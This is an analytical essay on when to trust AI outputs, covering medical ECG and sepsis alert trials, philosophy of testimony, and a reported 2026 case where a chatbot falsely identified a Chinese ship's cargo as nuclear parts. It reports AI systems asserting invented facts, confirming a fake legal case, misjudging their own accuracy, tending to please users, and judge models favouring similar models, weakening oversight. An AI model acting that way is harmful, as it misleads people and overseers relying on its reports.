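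Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. Nearly all the benefit came from patients with high-risk traces, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts this at 7 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. About a tenth of patients were high-risk, so this reduction accounts for the whole difference of 0.7 percentage points between the groups.

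These rounded figures imply that about 23 of every 100 high-risk patients died without an alert, and about 16 of every 100 died with one. If the alerts harmed nobody, then for every 100 sent, about 77 patients would have lived anyway, about 16 died despite the alert, and about 7 lived because of it.

Doctors gave more intensive care to the patients with alerts, but the trial did not establish how this saved lives. Deaths from heart problems among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which Lin called "shocking". But with roughly 800 such patients in each group, that is about 19 deaths versus 2, and the true reduction could plausibly be from 44% to 99%. The drop in heart deaths also accounts for only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100. In the control group, high-risk traces were followed by more deaths from cancer and sepsis as well, so the model seems to detect serious illness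 in general.

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who had no part in the study, told Merschel that the benefit might have come from closer attention and more testing, not from the predictions. Closer attention is presumably how any such alert would work, so the objection matters mainly if doctors could have picked the patients in a simpler way. Picking them at random couldn't have produced the same benefit, because only about 4 in 100 of all patients would have died, too few for even perfect care to prevent 7 deaths per 100. But the model's scores rose with age, heart rate and an early-warning score that hospitals already use. A simple rule based on those might have found many of the same patients, and the trial did not compare the model with such a rule.

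The trial has other limits. The doctors knew which patients had alerts, and because the researchers randomised individual patients, one doctor could have had patients in both groups. Doctors may have given flagged patients time and intensive-care beds that equally sick patients in the control group would otherwise have received, which would exaggerate the benefit. Low-risk patients did about equally well in both groups, but they were not competing for those beds. Only two hospitals, both in the same country, took part. Thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the algorithm.

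### What a trial can and cannot verify

The trial tested a policy of sending alerts above a fixed score and letting doctors respond as they saw fit. It did not verify individual alerts. A flagged patient who goes home healthy may be one of the 7 whom the alert saved or one of the 77 who would have survived anyway, and nothing in the patient's notes will show which. Satellite operators have the same problem after moving a satellite.

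The researchers could check the alerts as a group by using the control patients. The model scored these patients too, but their doctors received no alerts, so the researchers could see what happened to high-risk patients when nobody was warned. On the rounded figures, the model flagged about half of the control patients who died and about 8% of those who lived. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 6.6, so a flag raises the estimated probability of death from 4.3% to about 23%.

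A hospital that sends every alert can no longer measure how accurate the alarm is. Once doctors respond well, some patients who would have died survive, and their alerts look like false alarms. The share of alerts followed by a death falls from 23% to 16%, so the alarm looks less accurate because it is helping to prevent deaths. To measure its accuracy, the hospital would have to keep withholding some alerts, which is hard to defend once a trial has shown that they save lives.

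The result also applies only to the kinds of response that doctors chose. About 14 alerts were sent for each life saved, which is worthwhile if an alert leads to an examination and a few days of closer monitoring, but would be a poor reason to perform a dangerous operation on every flagged patient. The trial also provides no evidence for using the same score to decide whom to refuse surgery.

### Later trials

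The Taiwanese result is still somewhat unusual. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, includes no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, describes seven trials of early detection in which AI generally led to more diagnoses, but sometimes brought only modest improvements in outcomes such as deaths.

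*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tested ECG alerts for hearts that pump weakly in a trial and found no benefit in scans or deaths. Doctors ordered an ultrasound scan of the heart for 17.1% of patients in the alert group and 17.3% in the control group. The death rates were 4.3% and 4.5%, respectively. The alerts didn't lead to more scans, and even accurate alerts would show no benefit if doctors didn't act on them, so the similar death rates are little evidence of whether the model's judgments were right.

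The most encouraging result comes from an alarm that applies machine learning to nurses' records rather than heart traces, in real time. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of it in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. In the units with the alarm, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

Studies without randomisation are much harder to interpret. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 patients whose scores had set off an alert. Among the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded could end up in the second group because of the arrest. Staff may also have skipped patients they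 thought they could do little to help. Adjusting for recorded differences between the groups doesn't reliably remove either problem.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of alerts that automatically summon a hospital's emergency team when a patient's score is high. These alerts were also associated with fewer deaths, but other changes in care could explain the association. A repeat of the Taiwanese trial in another country would be stronger evidence than several such studies, but no repeat seems to have appeared.

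### The sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

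Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area of 0.63. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

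About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis, and after an alert the probability was 12%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. The system flagged nearly one patient in five, and staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one case.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after the clinician had already acted. Singh did not think Epic had made an error. The two teams had measured how well the model predicted different things, and only the Michigan team had tested for what doctors wanted, a warning before they suspected sepsis themselves.

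The model's inputs made the problem worse because they included orders for antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the later diagnosis seems to confirm it. But the doctor's suspicion led to both, much as the shutdown on the space station probably produced the pressure rise that seemed to confirm a leak. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports another study, of 77,000 patients, that found the same mismatch between when the model got its information and when doctors needed a warning.

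An alarm that draws on the staff's own suspicions can still be useful. The alarm based on nurses' records seems to do something similar, and it did well in its trial. One likely reason is that it can pass a nurse's concern on to a doctor who doesn't yet share it, whereas the sepsis alert often repeated a doctor's own concern to that same doctor.

### A record from comparable conditions

Even an accurate figure for a model's performance at one hospital may not apply at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version of the Epic sepsis model scored between 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and 0.83 in outside tests. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis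 was more common. Those are the hospitals that need it most.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it performed better than the first version in all four. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The table shows how it performed when each system set the alert to catch 60% of the cases tested. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published detection and false alarm rates.

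| Health system | Alert score needed | Patients with sepsis | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sepsis after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 3.5% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 1.8% | 15 | 20% |

An alert in Cleveland is about three times as informative as one in Oregon, but it is less likely to be right because sepsis is rarer in Cleveland. If Michigan alerted at a score of 35, as Cleveland does, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases. A doctor who moves between these hospitals would need to interpret the same alert differently in each.

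The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before having a blood count, because the model can't produce a dependable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all cases in Michigan, so the alert would catch only about 42% of the total.

The alert may also raise its own measured accuracy, the opposite of the Taiwanese alert's effect. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the study could count the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

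By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study was not designed to test whether the new alert reduces deaths. Other Epic models have the same problem as the sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that the company's models did worse and varied more in outside tests than in Epic's own figures. The review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget.

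### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about whether a system's accuracy has been tested than about whether anyone can explain its results. Medicine largely works this way already. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than a careful test.

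In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because patients with those beats were more likely to die suddenly. The explanation was sensible and the drugs did suppress the beats, but a randomised trial then found that two of them increased deaths.

On London's view, it is reasonable to use the heart-trace alarm in the hospitals that tested it, whatever features of the traces the model relies on. It is not reasonable to use the first sepsis alert, because outside tests did not confirm its reported accuracy. Both verdicts seem right. But Epic's 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 were both real measurements, and nobody could tell which one mattered without knowing what the model had learned to predict and when its inputs became available. Doctors may not need to know how a model produces its warnings, but somebody needs to know at least these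 two things about it to interpret its accuracy figures.

### When a computation counts as reliable

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a more detailed account in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, set it out and criticise it. As in *Beyond transparency*, whether a result deserves belief depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to true beliefs. People can't see that directly, so Durán and Formanek also ask them to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. They list four kinds:

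- verification and validation, which check that a program does the intended calculation and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when conditions or assumptions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

The heart-trace alarm is well validated because it was tested against a control group. Its robustness is less certain. Topol notes that the benefit was consistent across subgroups of patients, but all the patients came from two hospitals. The alarm's track record is mainly one successful trial. It was in use at 14 military hospitals by 2023, but that doesn't show that it worked there. Experts can read an ECG, but they can't say which of its features lead the model to predict a death.

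Before 2021, a hospital manager could have used the same list to defend the sepsis alert. Epic had validated it, hundreds of hospitals had installed it, and its inputs were familiar to any doctor. The theory does not imply that the manager's belief was justified, since the process was not reliable. But the case shows that the list gives little protection unless someone other than the developer does the checking and "history" means recorded outcomes rather than the number of customers.

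The first of Schmidt and Blatt's two objections is that reliability belongs to the whole process that forms a person's belief, including how the person interprets the result. In their example, a robot's display reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Likewise, a nurse who knows that 12% of sepsis alerts are right can form a sound belief from an alert, but a nurse who takes each alert as a diagnosis will usually be wrong.

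Their second objection is that the theory doesn't specify how often a process must be right, which depends on what is at stake. They say true beliefs should at least outnumber false ones. Neither medical alarm meets this standard if the resulting belief is that the patient has sepsis or will die, because at least 74% of those beliefs would be false. The heart-trace alarm meets it only if the belief is that the patient's risk is about 23%.

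The theory is limited as a guide to warnings because it covers when to believe them but not when to act on them. A doctor who expects a flagged patient to live should still act on the alert, just as a pilot who doubts a terrain warning should still act on it.

### Who answers for the alarm

Reliability may also not be enough if no one is accountable for it. Koskinen (2023) notes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists constantly depend on work they can't check. On a widely accepted view, this is acceptable because they trust colleagues who can be held responsible for fraud or carelessness. They can also rely on an instrument they don't understand if some trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it. With an opaque AI model there may be no such person, since nobody fully understands how it works and the model itself can't take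 responsibility. Scientists who use it would then be relying on it blindly.

Koskinen writes about scientific research, but the sepsis alert shows the same problem in a hospital. The model was a formula that a person could in principle have followed, but Epic owned it. Responsibility was divided among the company, the hospitals that switched it on and the doctors who received its alerts. The Michigan figures took about three years to produce and came from researchers outside the company. Singh called for more regulation and for open models that outsiders can test easily and hospitals can turn off.

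London's comparison with drugs suggests a reply. A doctor who prescribes lithium is accountable for that decision even without knowing how the drug works, because the doctor can know the trial results, watch for side effects and stop the treatment. In the same way, a named person could be responsible for the policy of using the heart-trace alarm by checking its results and switching it off if they got worse, even if that person couldn't explain any single alert.

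The reply works better for drugs than for software. Lithium is the same substance every year, but a model can change with an update, and a hospital's patients and record-keeping can change around it. Accountability for a model therefore requires continued testing, which is difficult when responses to an alarm change the outcomes it predicts. Koskinen's requirement that someone understand the instrument seems too strong for medicine, because it would also rule out useful drugs. At many hospitals, the first sepsis alert did not meet the weaker requirement that someone be able to detect a failure and have the authority to stop the system.

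### The case for practical judgment

Another tradition holds that no measure of reliability can replace a doctor's judgment about the individual patient. Kathryn Montgomery's *How Doctors Think* (2006) describes clinical medicine as using what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in a particular case when general rules don't settle it. A heart-trace alert might correctly predict that a man with advanced cancer will die within 90 days, but moving him to intensive care would still be wrong if he has chosen to spend that time at home.

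The Taiwanese trial supports this view. The alert drew doctors' attention to patients but recommended no treatment, so every benefit depended on what the doctors decided to do. Lin thought that patients with less obvious signs of illness gained most, because doctors would have given intensive care to the obviously ill anyway.

This view is weak because judgment can fail without anyone noticing. A doctor who dismisses an alert because the patient looks well may be doing so in the kind of case where the alert is most useful. The Superjet captain's confidence was poor evidence for a similar reason. Doctors are better placed than the captain because they can order a blood test or an ultrasound scan before deciding. Their judgment deserves the most weight when it rests on results like these or on something the model never had, such as the patient's wishes.

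### Do explanations help people catch errors?

There is only weak experimental evidence that explanations help doctors overrule a model when it is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

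The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference was too small to rule out chance, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Explanations can make errors harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people predict apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its whole formula were better at working out what it would predict, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted participants.

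*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports contrary evidence from people solving mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when they made those answers much easier to check. In a maze, a person can follow the suggested path and see whether it crosses a wall.

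A doctor could check an explanation more easily for the sepsis alert than for the heart-trace alarm. Highlighting part of a heart trace would give the doctor little to check, because nobody knows what a future death from cancer should look like there. If a sepsis alert listed its main reasons, a doctor who saw that the score had jumped because of an antibiotic order would know that the alert added little new information. A language model could write a fluent reason for either alarm, but the doctor would still have to check whether it was the real reason.

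Explanations are probably more useful to the people who test a model than to a doctor who receives an alert. A tester has time to ask why antibiotic orders are among the inputs, and needs to find the fault only once. The Michigan researchers, though, exposed the sepsis model's weakness mainly by comparing when it produced scores with when doctors acted. That required good records but no explanation of any particular score.

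## The chatbot report on a Chinese ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot. The public accounts mention no inspector, photograph or sensor that had observed the cargo, whereas a sepsis alert, though often wrong, starts from measurements of the patient.

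### From a question to a boarding party

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed people who knew about it. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo, and asked a chatbot about it. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the system combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It then wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.

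The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders treated it as accurate. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, and called off the boarding.

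One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and, in the source's judgment, "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that boarding the ship would have caused a serious diplomatic incident and could have led to a wider conflict.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The ship's name, the analyst's question and the chatbot's full answer are not public either. The most important unknown is what made officials look again. If a routine review caught the error, the military's safeguards worked, though very late, but if somebody just happened to feel uneasy, the next false report may get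 through.

The Pentagon and the analyst's command gave CNN no comment, and no official account seems to have followed. Feng quotes Chinese academics calling for cooperation on AI safety but does not quote any Chinese officials.

Many outlets repeated the story within days, but all relied on CNN, so their agreement adds almost nothing to its credibility. CNN blamed the chatbot for misidentifying the cargo and credited officials with discovering the problem. A summary line in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) instead blames the analyst for the error, and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery. CNN's four sources may not be fully independent, since they could have heard about the episode from the same colleagues. The outline is probably right, but the details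 are less certain.

### Tracing the claim back to the ship

The provenance of the claim has at least six links. The table gives a question that a reader could have asked about each one.

| Link | What it contributed | Question for a reader to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Someone filled in the manifest | A description of the goods | Did anyone compare it with the containers? |
| Intelligence staff gathered material on the ship | Other people's words about it | Which message mentions the cargo, and who sent it? |
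| The chatbot combined the material | The identification as nuclear components | Which item is it, and why would it have that use? |
| The analyst accepted the answer | A human sender | Did the analyst read the original documents? |
| AI formatted the report | Official headings and wording | Does every sentence still have a source? |
| The report circulated | More readers | Has anyone added evidence, or only passed it on? |

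On CNN's account, the nuclear claim first appeared at the third link. Everything after that made it look more authoritative without adding any evidence.

The chatbot could have made several kinds of mistake. People call them all hallucinations, but each would need a different check. It might have invented an item, which a reader could discover by searching the documents for it. It might have attached a real item to the wrong ship, and comparing the ship's identity across the documents would help catch this. Or it might have overstated the significance of a real item on the right ship. Vacuum pumps and carbon fibre can be used in machines that enrich uranium or in ordinary factories, and telling the difference may take a specialist.

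American intelligence agencies already have rules that should expose such a gap. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty and separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and Directive 206 requires them to cite sources in finished analysis. It isn't public whether either directive covered this report or whether the analyst followed them. A reference would help only if someone opened it, because a chatbot can invent references too.

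Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. Readers had reason to give the format some weight, because a passable intelligence report used to take training and several hours to write. Suppose that 95% of well-sourced reports and 20% of badly sourced ones once looked right. Looking right was then evidence of good sourcing, with a likelihood ratio of almost 5. If AI can make 95% of badly sourced reports look right too, the ratio falls to 1, and readers can no longer use the format to judge the sourcing.

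### An instrument or a witness

We have some reason to believe a pressure gauge because, if it works, its reading changes with the pressure. Testimony depends on the facts less directly. Someone who tells us what is in a crate has, we hope, looked inside or spoken to someone who did, and we can hold that person responsible for a lie or a careless mistake.

A language model's output depends on its training and the text it receives. If dockworkers had secretly swapped the ship's cargo overnight, leaving the paperwork and everyone's messages unchanged, the chatbot would have given the same answer. It was at best a tool for interpreting documents, but commanders treated its output almost as if it were an inspection of the hold.

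Philosophers disagree about whether such output could also be testimony. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that to tell people something is to assure them of it and take responsibility for its truth. A chatbot can't take responsibility, so on this view it can't testify. Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), gives more weight to whether a speaker's statements are reliable than to what the speaker believes. In one of her examples, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and the pupils gain knowledge that the teacher lacks. By the same reasoning, people might learn from a reliable chatbot even if it has no beliefs. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a middle position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020) and call some machine output "quasi-testimony".

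Lackey's view seems the better guide to whether to believe a chatbot, but Moran's explains more of what went wrong here. By sending a standard report, the analyst gave commanders an assurance that the chatbot couldn't. This made the report human testimony, but the analyst apparently hadn't checked the matter and had no good basis for vouching for it.

### When someone's word is enough

David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust witnesses only as far as experience shows that such witnesses tend to be right. Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that children could learn very little without these tendencies.

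The modern version of the dispute is about who has to supply the reasons. In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message presented as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. He argues that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally aim at truth. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) requires more of the listener, who must watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or incompetent.

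Chatbots weaken Burge's link between fluency and truth, because they produce intelligible messages whether or not those messages have a reliable basis. They also often lack the signs that Fricker's listener would look for, such as hesitation or vagueness when a person doesn't know the subject well.

A military command still can't investigate every sentence it reads, so it needs some default trust. But even Burge's rule gives way to stronger reasons, and there were two here: the claim was about something very rare, and acting on it could have been disastrous.

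Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ships on a route carries nuclear weapons parts, and that the chatbot recognises such parts 90% of the time and wrongly reports them on 1 harmless ship in 200. The likelihood ratio is 180, but the probability that its report is true is only 1.8%. If the analyst had good reason before the report to put the chance at 1 in 100 for this ship, the probability is 65%.

The larger figure holds only if the reason for suspicion was separate from the material the chatbot used. If an intercepted message made the analyst suspicious and the chatbot based its answer on the same message, treating the answer as confirmation would count the message twice.

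### Goldman's tests for experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

How well a chatbot argues is weak evidence that it is right. Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow the substance may still learn something from how well an expert answers objections. But a language model can answer almost any objection smoothly, even a correct one. Assessments by qualified people might help more, since developers and outside researchers test models extensively. A reader would still need to know which model the analyst had used and whether anyone had tested it on shipping documents.

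A chatbot has no financial stake in the ship's cargo, but it may be biased towards pleasing its user. If the analyst asked which items could be part of a nuclear programme, that wording would have encouraged it to list some. The analyst could have usefully checked the answer by asking separately for the most likely ordinary use of the same items.

Goldman gives particular weight to track records. A novice can't judge an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. Cargo claims can also be checked, because someone eventually unloads the ship. An agency could compare a few hundred of a chatbot's cargo identifications with port inspections. As with other rare dangers, this would reveal more about its false alarms than its misses. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Those errors would be useful evidence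 if someone had recorded them along with the correct answers.

According to Goldman, the weight of a second expert's agreement depends on how much likelier that expert is to agree with a true claim than with a false one, given that the first expert has already made it. A guru's devoted follower will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

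### Asking the chatbot again

The analyst's quickest check was to repeat the question, but a model can keep giving the same wrong answer, as a stuck sensor does. In Zhang and colleagues' exam results, a model was only about 1.5 times as likely to answer consistently when it was right as when it was wrong.

In 2023, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for court cases to support a lawsuit against an airline. When the lawyer asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT answered that it was and that legal databases contained it. The case didn't exist, and a judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

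Repeating a query is more useful for catching invented answers than for catching mistakes a chatbot makes consistently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers varied. Their method distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an area under the curve of 0.79, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Fresh queries about the ship might well have exposed an invented item of cargo by producing different items, but the chatbot could have misjudged a real vacuum pump the same way every time.

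Challenging the answer has the opposite problem, because a model may withdraw a correct claim. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged language models' answers and found that the models changed them 46% of the time, and that accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Newer models may change their answers less often, but a retraction is evidence that the answer was wrong only if a model is more likely to retract wrong answers than right ones.

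### Asking how sure it is

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Long Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested models' calibration on very difficult academic questions. When the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, the typical gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for every model in the main results. They had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong, which made overconfidence look worse than it would in ordinary use. But an analyst's question about an unusual cargo may also be unusually hard.

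Models do not always learn from their own failures either. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches and to estimate their scores before and after. Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right, averaged fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

Part of the explanation is how developers score models. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then only help. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

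*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The rule has the same logic as the action threshold for a warning.

OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models show how much willingness to abstain can matter. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, yet it gave nearly as many right answers. Abstaining more often makes a model safer to consult, but the answers it does give can still be unreliable. More than half of those from GPT-5-thinking-mini were wrong.

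Readers can also be overconfident in a model's answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' standard explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. A full intelligence report may therefore inspire more confidence than the words "probably centrifuge parts", even if it is no more accurate.

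### Asking a second model

A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but many models make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covered more than 350 models, and on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, unrelated mistakes would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), found that models acting as judges also favour models similar to themselves.

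By Goldman's test, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence when its errors are related to the first model's. Suppose the second model agrees with a true cargo claim 90% of the time, and that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases. It then agrees with 30% of false claims, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, with a 10% error rate and a one-in-three chance of making the same mistake, the ratio would be 27.

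The next table applies each of these ratios on its own to the claim that started at 1.8%. The inspection is assumed to find real parts 95% of the time and to mistake harmless goods for them once in 1,000 times.

| Further evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8% |
| The same model repeats the claim | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| A similar model agrees | 3 | 5% |
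| A model with unrelated errors agrees | 27 | 33% |
| Inspectors find the parts | 950 | 94% |

Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same bad document. If the intercepted messages were about another ship, a model from a different company wouldn't correct the error. A person who started from the original documents without seeing the chatbot's answer would be more independent, but could also make the same mistake about the ship. Evidence from the cargo itself would be better than a second reading by a model or a person.

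### Looking in the containers

In two earlier cases, governments checked such claims without a surprise boarding at sea. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none. In 2003 American and British intelligence indicated that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. Its owner agreed to divert it to Taranto in Italy, where inspectors found the parts.

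The *Yinhe* case also shows that people can make a false claim about a ship's cargo without AI. The search showed that the claim was false, but the accusation caused lasting resentment in China. An inspection therefore also needs justification, though less than an armed boarding does.

Diverting a ship may be harder during a war, but there is usually time to check the paperwork. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day. Unlike Petrov or the Superjet captain, commanders probably had an hour to ask for the original documents while aircraft kept the ship in sight. Sending aircraft to watch was mostly reversible, and perhaps defensible on weak evidence. Boarding was harder to reverse, so the sources should have been checked before anyone planned it.

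### Why people accept the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to automated advice and too little attention to other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to mention those events. Students also followed wrong recommendations from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

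Expertise only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Fluent advice from a language model can have a similar effect even on people who have learned about its weaknesses. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in AI. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained none. The trial was small and used written cases, so it can't show how often an intelligence analyst would make the same mistake.

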